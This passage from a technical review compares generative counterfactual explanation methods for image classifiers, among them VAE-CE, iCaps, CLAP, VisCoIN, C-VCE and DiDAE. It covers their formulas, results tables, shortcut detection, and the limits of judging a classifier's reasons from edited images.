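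Without the second discriminator, the decoder could learn to produce odd pictures that fool the first. The change discriminator's penalty also scales with the distance between the two codes in the chosen dimension, so a difference too small to produce a visible change incurs only a small penalty.

The pairs don't need names for the lines, but someone has to know when a single line has changed. MNIST doesn't include this information, so Poels and Menkovski wrote a program that thins each digit to a skeleton, follows the strokes and starts a new line wherever the direction changes too sharply. This supervision was noisier, and the change discriminator's accuracy fell to 87.1%. In both cases the researchers decided in advance what counts as one concept, and the classifier used dimensions shaped by that decision.

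### One concept per step

A VAE-CE explanation shows why an image belongs to one class rather than another. To explain image a, the model considers examples from the other class with a class probability above 0.95 and picks the one, image b, whose z_y is closest to a's. It then replaces the values in a's z_y with those in b's, step by step, and leaves z_x unchanged.

The order in which dimensions are replaced matters because they may still be partly entangled. Each intermediate image takes every dimension from either a or b, so n dimensions give 2ⁿ possible images, which form the nodes of a graph. From a node with k dimensions already replaced, the next step can replace any non-empty set of the remaining n − k, which gives 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1 outgoing steps. The whole graph has 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ steps. Eight dimensions give 256 nodes and 6,305 steps, which a computer can search easily. Twenty dimensions would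 give about a million nodes and 3.5 billion steps, so the method suits only short codes.

With the settings that Poels and Menkovski used, a step from image i to image j costs

w_ij = [ 0.5·(1 − D(x_j)) + (1 − CD(x_i, x_j)) ] · m,

where D is the GAN discriminator's probability that the new image is real, CD is the change discriminator's probability that one concept changed, and m is the number of dimensions replaced. A step may replace several dimensions at once, since small differences often have no visible meaning. The cheapest path from a to b becomes the explanation, and ideally each of its steps adds or removes one line. The classifier's score plays no part in choosing the path.

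### What the alignment cost measures

To evaluate these series, Poels and Menkovski introduced the explanation alignment cost. For the synthetic characters, they know which lines separate a from b, so they can draw an ideal series that changes one line per image and nothing else. They match the model's series to the ideal one in order, so that every image in each has at least one match in the other. Each match adds the squared difference between the two images' pixels to the total, plus 0.001 to discourage needless repetition. The lines could change in any order, so they compute the total for every order and keep the lowest.

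The table shows averages over 90 pairs of images, and lower values are better. The columns show three ways of moving from a to b, and the middle rows show other ways of supervising the dimensions.

| Model | All dimensions together | One dimension at a time | Cheapest path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline, with only the split code | 27.53 | 27.66 | 26.87 |
| Trained with a label for every line | 26.95 | 25.38 | 23.86 |
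| Trained on pairs that share a line | 27.87 | 28.90 | 26.52 |
| Trained on pairs that differ in one line | 26.84 | 26.22 | 23.24 |
| VAE-CE | 28.96 | 21.78 | 19.92 |

The full VAE-CE method scores 19.92, where lower is better, against 27.53 for the baseline with a smooth interpolation. Most of the improvement depends on having separate dimensions and changing them one at a time. When all the dimensions change together, VAE-CE has the worst score in the table, and changing them one at a time lowers it by about 7. The path search lowers it by a further 2, but it only slightly improves the baseline, whose dimensions are more entangled. The mutual information gap, which is high when the information about each concept is concentrated in one dimension, is 0.12 for the baseline and 0.49 for VAE-CE.

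Accuracy fell from 97.3% to 96.3% on the synthetic data and from 99.1% to 98.0% on MNIST, where the number of errors more than doubled. The reconstructions also got worse on both datasets. MNIST has no known concepts from which to compute an alignment cost, so Poels and Menkovski judged the MNIST series by eye. Single strokes appeared and disappeared, but the images were noisy, especially when a 0 turned into a 4.

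The alignment cost is a good measure of whether the series follows the process that generated the data, but it does not measure faithfulness to the classifier. Suppose two lines always distinguish a pair of classes and the classifier relies on only one of them. The ideal series changes both. An explanation that left out the unused line would describe the classifier better but get a worse score.

Poels and Menkovski also used the alignment cost to choose their training settings. They trained 176 models across the five methods and scored them on a separate set of 90 pairs. They tuned the competing methods in the same way, so the comparison was fair. But this tuning required a program that could draw the correct answer, and nobody has one for X-rays or photographs. For MNIST, they reused the settings from the synthetic data, which they had designed to resemble MNIST.

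### Where a gap can still open

The step from dimensions to label is simple in VAE-CE. The supplement gives the classifier as a single linear layer followed by a softmax, the standard conversion of several logits into probabilities. Changing dimension i from aᵢ to bᵢ therefore changes the logit for class c by exactly

w_ci · (bᵢ − aᵢ),

where w_ci is the layer's weight. It would be easy to print this number beside each image in the series. But neither the paper nor the supplement reports any class score along the steps, so the published results don't show which of the displayed changes mattered to the decision.

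One deep network, the encoder, computes the dimensions from an image, and another, the decoder, draws an image from the dimensions. Training pushes the two to agree but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the encoder raises one dimension both for a bar across the top of a character and for thick strokes. The decoder already gets stroke thickness from z_x, so when that dimension rises, it might draw only the bar. A viewer would see the bar appear and the score rise by the right amount, but would not learn that thick strokes also raise the score.

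Someone could look for this fault by feeding each decoded image back through the encoder and comparing the new class score with the one the linear layer predicted. This check still wouldn't find every omission, because the decoder might never draw the thick strokes that would reveal it.

### Running the classifier backwards

An invertible network removes the separate decoder. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, trained a network φ that turns an image x into a feature vector z = φ(x) through operations that all have exact inverses. Given z, the same network run backwards returns x = φ⁻¹(z), with nothing lost. A linear layer on top produces the logit:

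f(x) = wᵀz + b.

To raise the logit, they add a multiple α of the weight vector w to the features and run the network backwards:

x̃ = φ⁻¹(z + αw).

The new image has features z + αw, so its logit is

f(x̃) = wᵀ(z + αw) + b = f(x) + α·wᵀw.

The size of the change is therefore known before anyone sees the new image. If wᵀw is 4 and an image has a logit of 2, a step of α = −0.5 brings the logit to 0, the decision boundary, and α = −1 brings it to −2. The step needed to reach a given score can be calculated without a search. Classifying the new image gives the predicted score, apart from rounding errors, because the explanation and the classifier are the same function run in opposite directions. Their network classified 96.7% of test images correctly, so the design still allowed good accuracy on their simple artificial images.

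This shows whether the output changes, but not which visible change is responsible. A two-class decision has only one vector w, and moving along it changes every feature that the linear layer weights. Sixt and colleagues used drawings of two kinds of block animal that differ in leg position, and also made colour predict the class in ambiguous cases. When they changed one attribute at a time in the drawing program, leg position flipped the network's answer in 41.7% of cases and colour in 7.1%. A series along w can change both attributes, and α·wᵀw gives only the combined effect.

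Other directions besides w can give the same change in the logit. Adding any vector u with wᵀu = 0 to the step does not affect the logit but may produce a different-looking image. The argument for w is that it gives the shortest step in feature space, but a short step there may still change many visible attributes. Even though the network's inverse is exact, the viewer therefore has to work out which attribute mattered. In a user study, these image series did about as well overall as a plain grid of images sorted by score.

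### Several concepts, and a guarantee

*iCaps* (Jung, Lee et al., 2020) addresses that problem by giving the class several separate dimensions. It starts from a capsule network, in which small groups of neurons (capsules) each produce a vector. Each class has its own capsule in the last layer, and the length of that capsule's vector is the class score. *iCaps* adds a residual code for everything irrelevant to the class and a GAN that generates images from the class capsule's vector and the residual code. Training swaps residual codes between images of different classes and penalises any effect on the logits. Another network, much like DISSECT's disentangler, keeps the elements of the capsule's vector distinct.

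Their main test checked whether label information had leaked into the residual code. They trained a new classifier on that code alone, and it predicted the CelebA gender labels correctly 50.1% of the time, no better than chance. The same test gave about 79% for two earlier methods of splitting a code this way. Classification accuracy on CelebA was 98.4%, compared with 97.4% for the capsule network they started from, but on photographs of house numbers it fell from 97.1% to 92.0%.

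A classifier built on the dimensions it shows can reveal a shortcut very directly. If its score is the length of a vector, the score is easy to break down, since the squares of the elements add up to the square of the score. Jung and colleagues print the eight values for a woman whom the network classified correctly with a score of 0.999. By this arithmetic, the element they call "smiling" accounts for about 27% of the squared score, skin tone for 22%, beard for 17% and age for less than 1%. Smiling doesn't make someone a woman, but twice as many women as men smile in CelebA, and the network had evidently learned this correlation.

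The names of the CelebA elements are less certain than the numbers. Jung and colleagues chose the names by looking at test photographs with high or low values, which makes it hard to separate attributes that often occur together. Squaring the elements also discards their signs, so if the other elements stay fixed, moving one from −0.5 to 0.5 lowers the score and then restores it, although the picture may change a great deal.

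Taeb and colleagues wanted a guarantee that each dimension corresponds to one real attribute. Their model, CLAP, is a VAE with a linear classifier on top. It trains two encoders that share a decoder. One receives only the image and makes the predictions. The other also receives the labels, which help it find the true attributes. The shared decoder brings the first encoder's code closer to the second's.

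They prove that with unlimited data, the dimensions used for prediction equal the true attributes except for their order and scale, and that no classifier could predict the labels better. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The attributes vary independently of one another among images with the same label.
- Their distribution changes enough from one label to another.
- The images contain no noise, although an extension covers noisy ones.
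- A simple classifier is the best possible one, given the true attributes.

The first assumption is doubtful for faces, since make-up and long hair often go together among people with the same label. The second is hard to meet in practice. With only one label, as in a plain smile classifier, CLAP separated the attributes less well. "True attribute" here means anything in the image whose distribution depends on the label, including a hospital's mark that appears more often on X-rays of sick patients.

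On three sets of computer-drawn objects, CLAP's accuracy was above 99%, and its traversals appeared to change the intended attributes one at a time. CLAP penalises each dimension it uses and counts that dimension's roles in drawing and prediction together, so using one dimension for both incurs a smaller penalty than using two. Without this penalty, the model used some dimensions for the picture and others for the prediction. It still classified from its own latent code, but moving the dimensions that decided the class would have changed little in the picture. Building the classifier on the latent dimensions therefore does not guarantee that traversals show what decides the class, and something in the training has to make the model use the same dimensions for both.

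Real medical images are harder to judge. On chest X-rays with 14 disease labels, CLAP reached 90.3% accuracy and produced separate dimensions that its creators interpreted as heart shape and lung shape, but they had no known answer to check these against. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2023), in *Learning disentangled representations for explainable chest X-ray classification using Dirichlet VAEs*, also put linear classifiers on top of a VAE, with 1,024 latent dimensions. For each X-ray, they produced a series of images by moving the dimension to which the predicted class was most sensitive. Some series changed the lower edges of the lungs, where doctors look for fluid. Others changed written annotations, medical devices or the position of the shoulders, which suggests that the classifiers relied on shortcuts. Harkness and colleagues assessed the series by eye, and one dimension out of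 1,024 may account for very little of a decision.

### Concepts drawn by a ready-made generator

VAEs produce blurry images, which limits all these designs on detailed photographs. *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues, 2024) therefore connects a built-in design to a pretrained StyleGAN2. Its system, VisCoIN, condenses features from the hidden layers of an ordinary classifier into 64 concepts for faces, or 256 for birds and cars. A linear layer predicts the class from these concepts, and a small network, the concept translator, turns them into a latent code for the generator. To see what a concept means, a user multiplies its value by up to 4 and looks at the new image.

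VisCoIN predicts the class from the concepts, so it is a new classifier that imitates the original. It does this well, with 79.4% accuracy on 200 bird species against the original's 80.6%, and the same accuracy as the original on young and old faces.

Unlike most of this group, Parekh and colleagues measure what they call faithfulness. They multiply each concept's value by its weight to find its contribution to the predicted class, then divide by the largest contribution to get a relevance of at most 1. They set every concept with a relevance above a threshold to zero, generate a new image and classify it. Faithfulness is how far the probability of the original class falls, compared with an image generated from the unaltered concepts. The table shows the median fall over 1,000 images at a threshold of 0.1. FLINT and FLAEM are earlier networks that also classify from learned concepts but have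 ordinary decoders. For the random column, the researchers removed the same number of concepts, chosen at random.

| Images | Random concepts | FLINT | FLAEM | VisCoIN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faces, young or old | 0.030 | 0.254 | 0.091 | 0.267 |
| Birds, 200 species | 0.034 | 0.004 | below 0.001 | 0.251 |
| Cars, 196 models | 0.035 | 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.161 |

The FLINT and FLAEM columns are strong evidence against the claim that what such a classifier shows cannot differ from what it uses. Both networks compute the class from their concepts, so the concepts they rank as relevant do affect the decision. Yet on birds and cars, removing those concepts from the decoded image made almost no difference to its class. Perhaps the decoded images were already too poor for the class to be recognisable. Either way, someone looking at the images would not have seen what the network used.

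VisCoIN does much better, but a fall of 0.25 still leaves a lot of probability that the removed concepts don't explain. The test also removes many concepts at once, so it gives little information about any single one. In one example, raising a concept made a face both squint and grow a beard. In a separate consistency test, a classifier could tell images with a high value of a concept from those with a value of zero in 83% to 86% of cases. Like DISSECT's Distinctness, this test can't rule out a concept that mixes two attributes.

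Parekh and colleagues, whose training includes a classifier loss like StylEx's, also found that increasing the weight of this loss made the concepts more faithful but the images less similar to the photographs.

### A bottleneck inside a diffusion model

Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, applied the idea to diffusion models. Their system, C-VCE, predicts the probability of each labelled attribute, such as "smiling" or "young", at the narrowest point of the network that removes noise. A user can overwrite any probability, and the rest of the network continues from the altered values. A mask confines the edit to the regions that matter most for the target attribute, and the rest of the picture stays close to the original.

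They measured validity by the flip rate, using a separate classifier to label the edited faces. When they asked for a smile, it labelled 97.9% of the edited faces as smiling, against 99.8% for an existing diffusion method. Their edits changed the pixels about 31% less on average, and a face detector failed on fewer of the results (2.4% against 3.8%).

These figures show that C-VCE can edit a smile convincingly, but not that it can explain a decision. The training objective has one term for removing noise and one for predicting the attributes, but includes no class that depends on those attributes. In the smile experiment, the attribute being switched is therefore also the class being tested, so the result can't show whether a smile classifier relies on the mouth, the cheeks or the make-up. The picture also doesn't depend on the displayed attributes alone, because the later layers receive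 the network's earlier features as well as the altered list of attributes.

Another experiment shows that this can hide information an auditor needs. Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women's faces, a very rare combination in CelebA. The older method produced faces that the judging classifier accepted as bearded in 74.8% of cases, often with visible artefacts. C-VCE did so in only 1.3% and mostly left the faces unchanged. Oueslati and colleagues regard this as respecting the data, and the images are more plausible. But an auditor needs a picture of a woman with a beard and otherwise unchanged features to find out whether a gender classifier responds to beards or to something that usually accompanies them.

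## The view that directions from a frozen encoder can be tested one at a time

StylEx and DISSECT need a new generator for every classifier, and VAE-CE needs a new classifier. Some researchers think neither is necessary. Large image encoders trained on captioned pictures, such as OpenAI's CLIP, already represent much of what people can name in a photograph, and lists of directions in CLIP's latent space are publicly available. An auditor could take such a list, visualize the effect of moving along each direction, and keep the directions that change the tested classifier's decision.

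Bender and colleagues built the most complete system of this kind, Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders (DiDAE), and described it in October 2026. Bender and Morik (2026) had published a simpler version in January, in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*.

### One edit in a fixed code

An ordinary diffusion autoencoder trains its encoder and generator together. DiDAE keeps the encoder frozen and trains only the generator to produce an image from the encoder's code z. The same generator works for every classifier in a domain such as faces or tissue slides, and users can download one for everyday photographs.

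CLIP's code has only 768 numbers, so it leaves out much of the picture. As in other diffusion autoencoders, a noise image supplies the rest, such as pose, layout and texture. DiDAE recovers this noise from the photograph, then redraws the photograph from the same noise and an edited code,

z′ = z + δv,

where v is a direction of length 1 and δ is the size of the step. An image's position along v is its coefficient c, so moving from c to c′ means that δ = c′ − c.

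A set of directions is called a dictionary, and Bender and colleagues tried three kinds. If someone has labelled the training images, they use a method called orthogonal Procrustes. It looks for perpendicular directions, the columns of Ω, that minimise

‖ZΩ − S‖², subject to ΩᵀΩ = I,

where each row of Z is an image's code (minus the average code) and each row of S holds its labels. Because the directions are perpendicular, moving along "blond" leaves the coefficient for "male" exactly where it was. The picture may still change in both respects, since that depends on how the generator draws the new code.

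Without labels, the directions come from singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the codes vary along them. These directions may not correspond to meaningful features. On Square, a synthetic set of pictures of a small square on a plain background, SVD found directions for the brightness of the square and of the background but mixed the square's horizontal and vertical positions.

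The third kind comes from a sparse autoencoder, which learns many more directions than the code has dimensions and describes each image with only a few of them. Bender and colleagues tested one on pictures that each contained about four of 1,000 possible three-digit numbers. Switching off one direction's coefficient erased the matching number and left its neighbours unchanged. They kept only the examples in which re-encoding the edited picture showed that the chosen coefficient, and no other, was switched off. The examples show that clean edits are possible, but not how often they happen.

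### How far to move

The January version fitted a linear score P(z) = wᵀz that imitated the classifier, and then moved far enough along v to reverse the sign of that score exactly. The step was

δ = −2P(z) / wᵀv.

If the score is 2 and wᵀv is 0.5, the step is −8. If the direction barely affects the classifier's score and wᵀv is only 0.01, the step is −400, and the generator has to produce an image from a code unlike any it was trained on.

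For each direction, the October version records the lowest and highest coefficients among a set of validation images, and an edit moves an image's coefficient to one of these two extremes. This may not be far enough to flip the decision. In the example above, the imitation score reaches zero after a step of −4. If the photograph's coefficient is 3 and the lowest recorded value is −2, the edit lowers it by 5 and should flip the decision. If the lowest recorded value is 0, the edit can lower it by only 3, and the ranking described below skips that photograph.

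This rule limits each coefficient separately, so it still allows unusual combinations, such as the largest recorded value for "beard" on a woman's face. An auditor may want to test such combinations, but the generator was trained on few examples of them.

### From candidates to verified flips

To find which of several thousand directions a classifier uses, DiDAE goes through these steps:

1. Fit a linear imitation of the classifier on the dictionary's coefficients, using lasso regression, which sets most of the weights to zero. The directions with non-zero weights become the candidates.
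2. For each photograph and candidate, calculate whether the largest permitted edit should flip the decision.
3. If it should, draw the edited photograph and give it to the real classifier.
4. If the decision changes, encode the new picture again and check that the coefficient moved in the intended direction. If it did, count a verified flip.
5. Rank the directions by their verified flips.

Step 3 is important because an edit that flips the imitation's prediction may not change the real classifier's. In one experiment, a direction that an automatic naming program had called "hertfordshire" had 309 predicted flips, the second most of any direction, but only four of them passed the remaining steps.

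Step 1 can miss directions that the classifier uses. When two directions carry nearly the same information, lasso often keeps one and drops the other, so a direction's absence from the ranking is only weak evidence that the classifier ignores it.

### Freight cars and passenger cars

The main example uses two classes of railway car from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Bender and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell them apart using features from DINOv3, an image encoder from Meta. Their dictionary was a public sparse autoencoder, not fitted to this classifier, with 6,144 directions in CLIP's latent space.

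People usually interpret such a dictionary by looking at the photographs with the highest coefficients. The dominant direction here is "trains", which doesn't help an auditor understand how the classifier separates the two classes, because both consist of railway cars.

Ranking by verified flips gave a much shorter list of four directions. "Bin" came first, "tracks" second with 40 verified flips, and graffiti third. The automatic names were a poor guide to what the directions changed. In the edited pictures, "bin" and another direction, "travelling", altered the body of the car, which is a legitimate reason for the classifier to change its answer. Graffiti is a shortcut that an earlier search for misleading features in ImageNet had also reported for freight cars, but nobody had reported the tracks.

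The "tracks" edits are hard to interpret. They show a view straight down the track, often with no railway car left in it, and the classifier labels the empty track as a freight car. Such an edit makes the rails more prominent but also removes the passenger car. The classifier has only two classes and must assign one of them even to an empty track, so we can't tell whether the rails caused the label to change.

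Bender and colleagues used counterfactual knowledge distillation to repair the classifier. A teacher, in this case the paper's first author, decides which directions are shortcuts, and the classifier then trains on the edited pictures with their original labels. For "tracks", this raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. The average gives equal weight to four groups (freight and passenger cars, each with and without tracks).

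That is weak evidence that the classifier relied on tracks. Before the repair, it misclassified only 1 of 28 freight cars with tracks and 1 of 17 passenger cars with tracks. One more correct answer among those 28 freight cars would raise the four-group average by 0.9 points, about as much as the whole improvement. Also, if an edit removes the passenger car from a training picture, keeping the original label trains the classifier to label an empty track as a passenger car.

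### A planted water jet

A second ImageNet experiment gives better evidence. Fireboat photographs often show a jet of water, while lifeboat photographs usually don't. Bender and colleagues strengthened this link by training a classifier only on fireboats with a jet and lifeboats without one. The water-jet direction then ranked first. Of its 444 predicted flips, 109 changed the real classifier's decision, and 92 of those were verified. In the published examples, a jet appears or disappears while the boat stays the same.

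The repair also raised accuracy on real photographs, and the gain was larger on those without a jet (from 93.4% to 98.1%) than on those with one (from 98.8% to 99.3%). The generator may have changed other things in its pictures, but training on them made the classifier depend less on the jet.

Bender and colleagues chose the training photographs using the same water-jet direction that the ranking later had to find. This favoured the method, because the dictionary was certain to contain that direction. They present the result as a check on the ranking, not as a discovery.

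The table shows all four repairs. Gain is the share of the remaining error that the repair removed.

| Task | Shortcut | Average group accuracy before | After | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three-digit numbers | a second number | 74% | 87% | 48.7% |
| Crocodile or lizard | surroundings | 57% | 64% | 16.3% |
| Freight or passenger car | tracks, graffiti | 96.4% | 97.2% | 21.6% |
| Fireboat or lifeboat | water jet | 95.5% | 98.1% | 58.4% |

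In the number task, the two numbers that the classifier used ranked first and second, and no other direction had a verified flip. So redrawing a picture did not by itself produce false positives, at least with simple images.

For crocodiles and lizards, Bender and colleagues tested directions in pairs, lowering one coefficient and raising another. Changing a single coefficient within its permitted range often isn't enough to move a photograph across the decision boundary. The paired edits could replace rocks with grass behind an unchanged lizard, but if the classifier's prediction then flips, the result doesn't test either direction alone.

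### When one change is not enough

Bender and colleagues also compared DiDAE with other methods on three classifiers with planted shortcuts. The Square classifier should use the brightness of the small square but can use the background. The blond-hair classifier can use gender, and the tumour classifier can use differences in how hospitals stain tissue. In the table, "confirmed flips" is the share of photographs for which an edit changed the predictions of both the classifier and a separately trained copy, which excludes edits that exploit a quirk of one network. SCE, a slower method, uses the classifier's gradient to search for each edit. The single-direction method is an ordinary diffusion autoencoder with one direction per classifier.

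| Task | Method | Confirmed flips | Gain | Images per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square | DiDAE | 81.9% | 77.0% | 47.8 |
| Square | SCE | 92.1% | 90.6% | 0.02 |
| Square | Single direction | 0.0% | 0.0% | 57.1 |
| Blond hair | DiDAE | 58.9% | 35.5% | 14.3 |
| Blond hair | SCE | 96.5% | 23.4% | 0.02 |
| Blond hair | Single direction | 53.6% | 5.0% | 15.6 |
| Tumour | DiDAE | 58.3% | 35.0% | 0.35 |
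| Tumour | SCE | 43.0% | 22.2% | 0.02 |
| Tumour | Single direction | 41.8% | 12.5% | 1.07 |

The DiDAE figures are averages over four runs, but the SCE figures for hair and tumours come from one run each. DiDAE's Gain on tumours varied by about 10 points between runs, so its lead there is uncertain.

On blond hair, DiDAE flipped far fewer decisions than SCE but produced more useful training pictures. Bender and colleagues explain that the classifier relied about equally on hair and gender. If an edit changes only the hair, the face still counts towards the original answer, so the decision has about an even chance of flipping. SCE often flips decisions by painting masks and textures over the face.

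Any method that tests directions one at a time and counts how often the classifier's answer flips can miss features the classifier relies on. Removing one of these features alone may never change the answer, as with the sick leaf in the StylEx experiments. Recording how much the logit moves after every edit, as AttFind does, would reveal more of them.

The repair experiments also indicate how cleanly the directions are separated. If every direction had one fixed meaning, a teacher could label whole directions and do as well as by judging each picture. On Square, labelling directions did just as well, with a Gain of 80.1% compared with 79.2% for judging pictures. On blond hair, the Gain fell from 32.7% with judged pictures to 20.9% with labelled directions, a drop that Bender and colleagues attribute to less cleanly separated directions.

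### Directions from the classifier's own counterfactuals

DiDAE can only find directions that are in its dictionary. An earlier line of work avoided this limit by taking directions from edits that had already changed the classifier's prediction. *Generating Counterfactual Trajectories with Latent Diffusion Models for Concept Discovery* (Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues, 2024) introduced the CDCT method and applied it to a classifier of eight kinds of skin lesion.

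CDCT first uses a diffusion model, guided by the classifier's gradient, to edit every training photograph towards each of the other seven diagnoses. It keeps the intermediate images, so 23,868 photographs give about 1.86 million images. A VAE then learns to compress these images. Since they differ largely in ways that affect the classifier, the VAE's latent dimensions should capture those differences. Finally, a search adapted from AttFind sets each dimension in turn to whole numbers from −3 to 3 and records how the probability of each diagnosis changes.

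In a test on melanomas and moles, all of the full counterfactuals flipped the classifier's decision, compared with 87% for an earlier diffusion method. The test for individual dimensions was much easier. Their "success rate" is the share of images for which the target probability rose at all, even from 0.10 to 0.11. The published dimensions scored between 65% and 84%. An edit with no consistent effect might score around 50%, so the lower scores are unimpressive.

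Some dimensions were informative anyway. One added dark corners, a known artefact in these photographs, and raised the probability of melanoma in 73% of cases. Another added a white patch to the centre of the lesion and raised the probability of dermatofibroma, a harmless skin growth, in 65%. Dermatologists also use a white, scar-like patch to recognise dermatofibroma. But one dimension that was highly relevant to every diagnosis mixed several changes and had no clear meaning. Varshney and colleagues had trained the VAE to favour accurate reconstruction over disentanglement because skin diagnosis depends on fine texture.

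The search through single dimensions misses any attribute that depends on several dimensions at once. *Discovering Concept Directions from Diffusion-based Counterfactuals via Latent Clustering* (Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor method, CDLC, that replaces this search. CDLC encodes each photograph and its counterfactual, subtracts one code from the other, and scales the difference to length 1. It then groups differences that point in similar directions and averages each group to get one direction, which yields between five and eight directions per diagnosis. The main experiments use the encoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion, so CDLC needs no VAE training.

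Finding the directions for melanoma took about 15 minutes on an ordinary processor instead of 80 on a graphics card, and storage fell from 314 to 69 megabytes. But making the counterfactuals still took more than 40 hours with either method, and an auditor would have to repeat that for every new classifier. DiDAE's main practical advantage is that it avoids this computation.

CDLC's success rates ranged from 70% to 85% on the same easy test, and they depend on the step size. For a direction that added white structures and irregular vessels, increasing the step from 60 to 80 raised the rate from 52% to 70% but worsened FID from 31 to 51. The directions also worked much better for some diagnoses than for others. At least one direction raised the target probability by 5 percentage points or more in 85% of images for benign keratosis, but in only 41% for squamous cell carcinoma, a type of skin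 cancer.

Many of the directions turned the lesion pink or violet, whatever the diagnosis. Varshney and colleagues suggest that the generator may tend to add these colours, the classifier may have learned a correlation with colour, or the colours may be real signs of disease. They decided not to interpret colour changes on their own, and propose repeating the edits in greyscale to separate the explanations. Until someone does, the rise in probability could come from the structures that the edit adds, the tint, or both.

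### What a verified flip leaves open

DiDAE's verification would not settle the question of the pink tint either. A flip counts as verified if the classifier's prediction changes and the chosen coefficient, as measured by the encoder, moves in the right direction, however slightly. The other coefficients are free to change as well. Suppose an edit meant to add graffiti to a passenger car also blurs its windows, and the blur changes the prediction. If the graffiti coefficient has also gone up, the flip is still verified. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that the check confirms only that the coefficient moved.

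How much the generator adds seems to depend on the dataset. Bender and colleagues found that far fewer predicted flips still occurred once the generator drew the image on ImageNet than on faces or squares, and many of those that did occur changed the image more than necessary. They suspect ImageNet photographs fall into separate clusters, so a small step in the code may force the generator to jump to a different scene, but they have not tested this. Even on faces, the choice of generator affects the result. With corresponding directions for hair and gender, one generator gave a Gain of 32.7%, and another, which works from a different kind of code, gave 18.3%.

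An auditor could estimate what share of the label changes is due to the generator by moving the same photographs an equal distance along random directions. If those edits change the classifier's label nearly as often, the named direction explains little. The auditor could also catch many edits that alter more than one attribute by re-encoding the edited images and listing every coefficient that changed, instead of checking only one.

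The dictionary can also miss features when the classifier uses a different encoder, as in both ImageNet experiments. DINOv3 may encode a detail that CLIP does not. That detail stays in the noise, which DiDAE does not target when editing, so no direction in the dictionary can reveal it. Such omissions can be serious. In the StylEx retina experiment, a generator trained without the classifier missed every sign of disease. If the linear imitation predicts the classifier's scores poorly, the code may lack something the classifier uses.

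Even a clean edit explains a direction only if the viewer can understand it. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, tested this with a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, as the viewer. They showed it examples for one direction of a sparse autoencoder and asked which of two new photographs would have the higher coefficient, so guessing would be right half the time. For bird photographs and DINOv3 features, its accuracy was 66.3% after seeing the photographs with the highest coefficients. Adding edited images raised this to 68.2%, while adding photographs with low coefficients instead raised it to 73.0%. On ImageNet, the edited images reduced accuracy from 74.7% to 71.4%. Edited images therefore do not always make a direction easier to understand than well-chosen real photographs do.

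Classifiers may not even use single directions. Bender and colleagues deleted the shortcut's direction from the encoder's code and retrained a linear classifier on what remained. On blond hair, this gave a Gain of 22.6%, compared with 70.6% for training on edited pictures. Bender and Morik think that encoders store the same information in several directions, so deleting one leaves the others in place, while editing a picture changes them all.

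*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result from inside an aircraft classifier. Blurring the parts of a photograph linked to a sparse feature weakened the classifier's evidence more than blurring random parts. Suppressing the feature directly had a much smaller effect and never changed the final prediction. If that is typical, DiDAE can flip a decision by changing one coefficient in the encoder's code partly because the redrawn picture changes many of the classifier's features at once.

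## The view that a changed output need not reveal the classifier's reasons

If an edit changes many features at once, a flipped decision doesn't show which of them mattered. Sceptics think this problem affects every method that explains a classifier through a generator. These methods measure f(G(z)), the combined function from latent value to image to score, but are used to explain the classifier f alone.

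Suppose a₁, a₂ and so on are an image's attributes. To a first approximation, one step along a latent dimension changes the logit by

Δlogit = w₁·Δa₁ + w₂·Δa₂ + …,

where Δaᵢ is how much the generator changes attribute i, and wᵢ is how strongly the classifier responds to it. A traversal gives the total, and a viewer can see some of the Δaᵢ. The explanation is supposed to reveal the weights, but many different sets of weights give the same total.

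### A smile and a tag

Suppose that smiling people in a set of training photographs tend to wear brighter name tags. A smile classifier trained on these photographs has learned to use only the tag. Its logit is 4 × (tag brightness), where brightness is measured relative to the average tag.

The generator has learned the same association, and one of its latent dimensions raises smile by 1.0 and tag brightness by 0.3. Moving along this dimension raises the logit by 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. For a face with a tag brightness of −0.15, the logit goes from −0.6 to 0.6 and the probability of "smiling" from 0.35 to 0.65, which flips the prediction. A viewer sees a smile appear, probably overlooks the slightly brighter tag, and wrongly concludes that the classifier responds to smiles.

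More images from the same traversal wouldn't distinguish the two classifiers, because a classifier whose logit is 1.2 × (smile) would show the same rise at every step. Telling them apart requires changing one attribute while holding the other fixed.

| Edit | Change in smile | Change in tag | Logit change, tag classifier | Logit change, smile classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traversal | +1.0 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
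| Smile only | +1.0 | 0 | 0 | +1.2 |
| Tag only | 0 | +0.3 | +1.2 | 0 |

The simplest way to make the smile-only edit is to paste the original tag back into the edited photograph. If the logit returns to its original value, the smile contributed nothing. Pasting is harder for attributes such as age or lighting, which have no single location, and a visible seam might affect the logit.

A second latent dimension can also be used to change the smile without changing the tag, if it mixes the two attributes in different proportions. Suppose it raises smile by 0.2 and tag brightness by 0.5. Moving the original dimension by 1 and this one by −0.6 raises smile by 0.88 and leaves the tag unchanged. With either method, the auditor must already suspect the tag.

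### Features the generator leaves out

If a classifier relied only on a tag in the image, and the generator drew the same tag on every face, moving along the generator's smile dimension would not change the logit, and no traversal could show that the classifier uses tags. A generator left out relevant features in this way in the StylEx retina experiment, where an ordinary generator drew no signs of disease.

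Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2022), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, explain why omissions are hard to avoid. An autoencoder loses information unless its training is perfect and its code has exactly as many dimensions as the data vary in. Even a perfectly trained GAN may have no unique code for a given photograph. They therefore prefer a normalizing flow, an invertible generator that gives every image exactly one code. A flow needs a lot of memory, however, because every layer must be as large as the image. For large images they use autoencoders and GANs instead, which can lose information.

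Training the generator with the classifier also helps with omissions, because StylEx's classifier loss would penalise a copy that had lost its tag.

### Changes the classifier ignores

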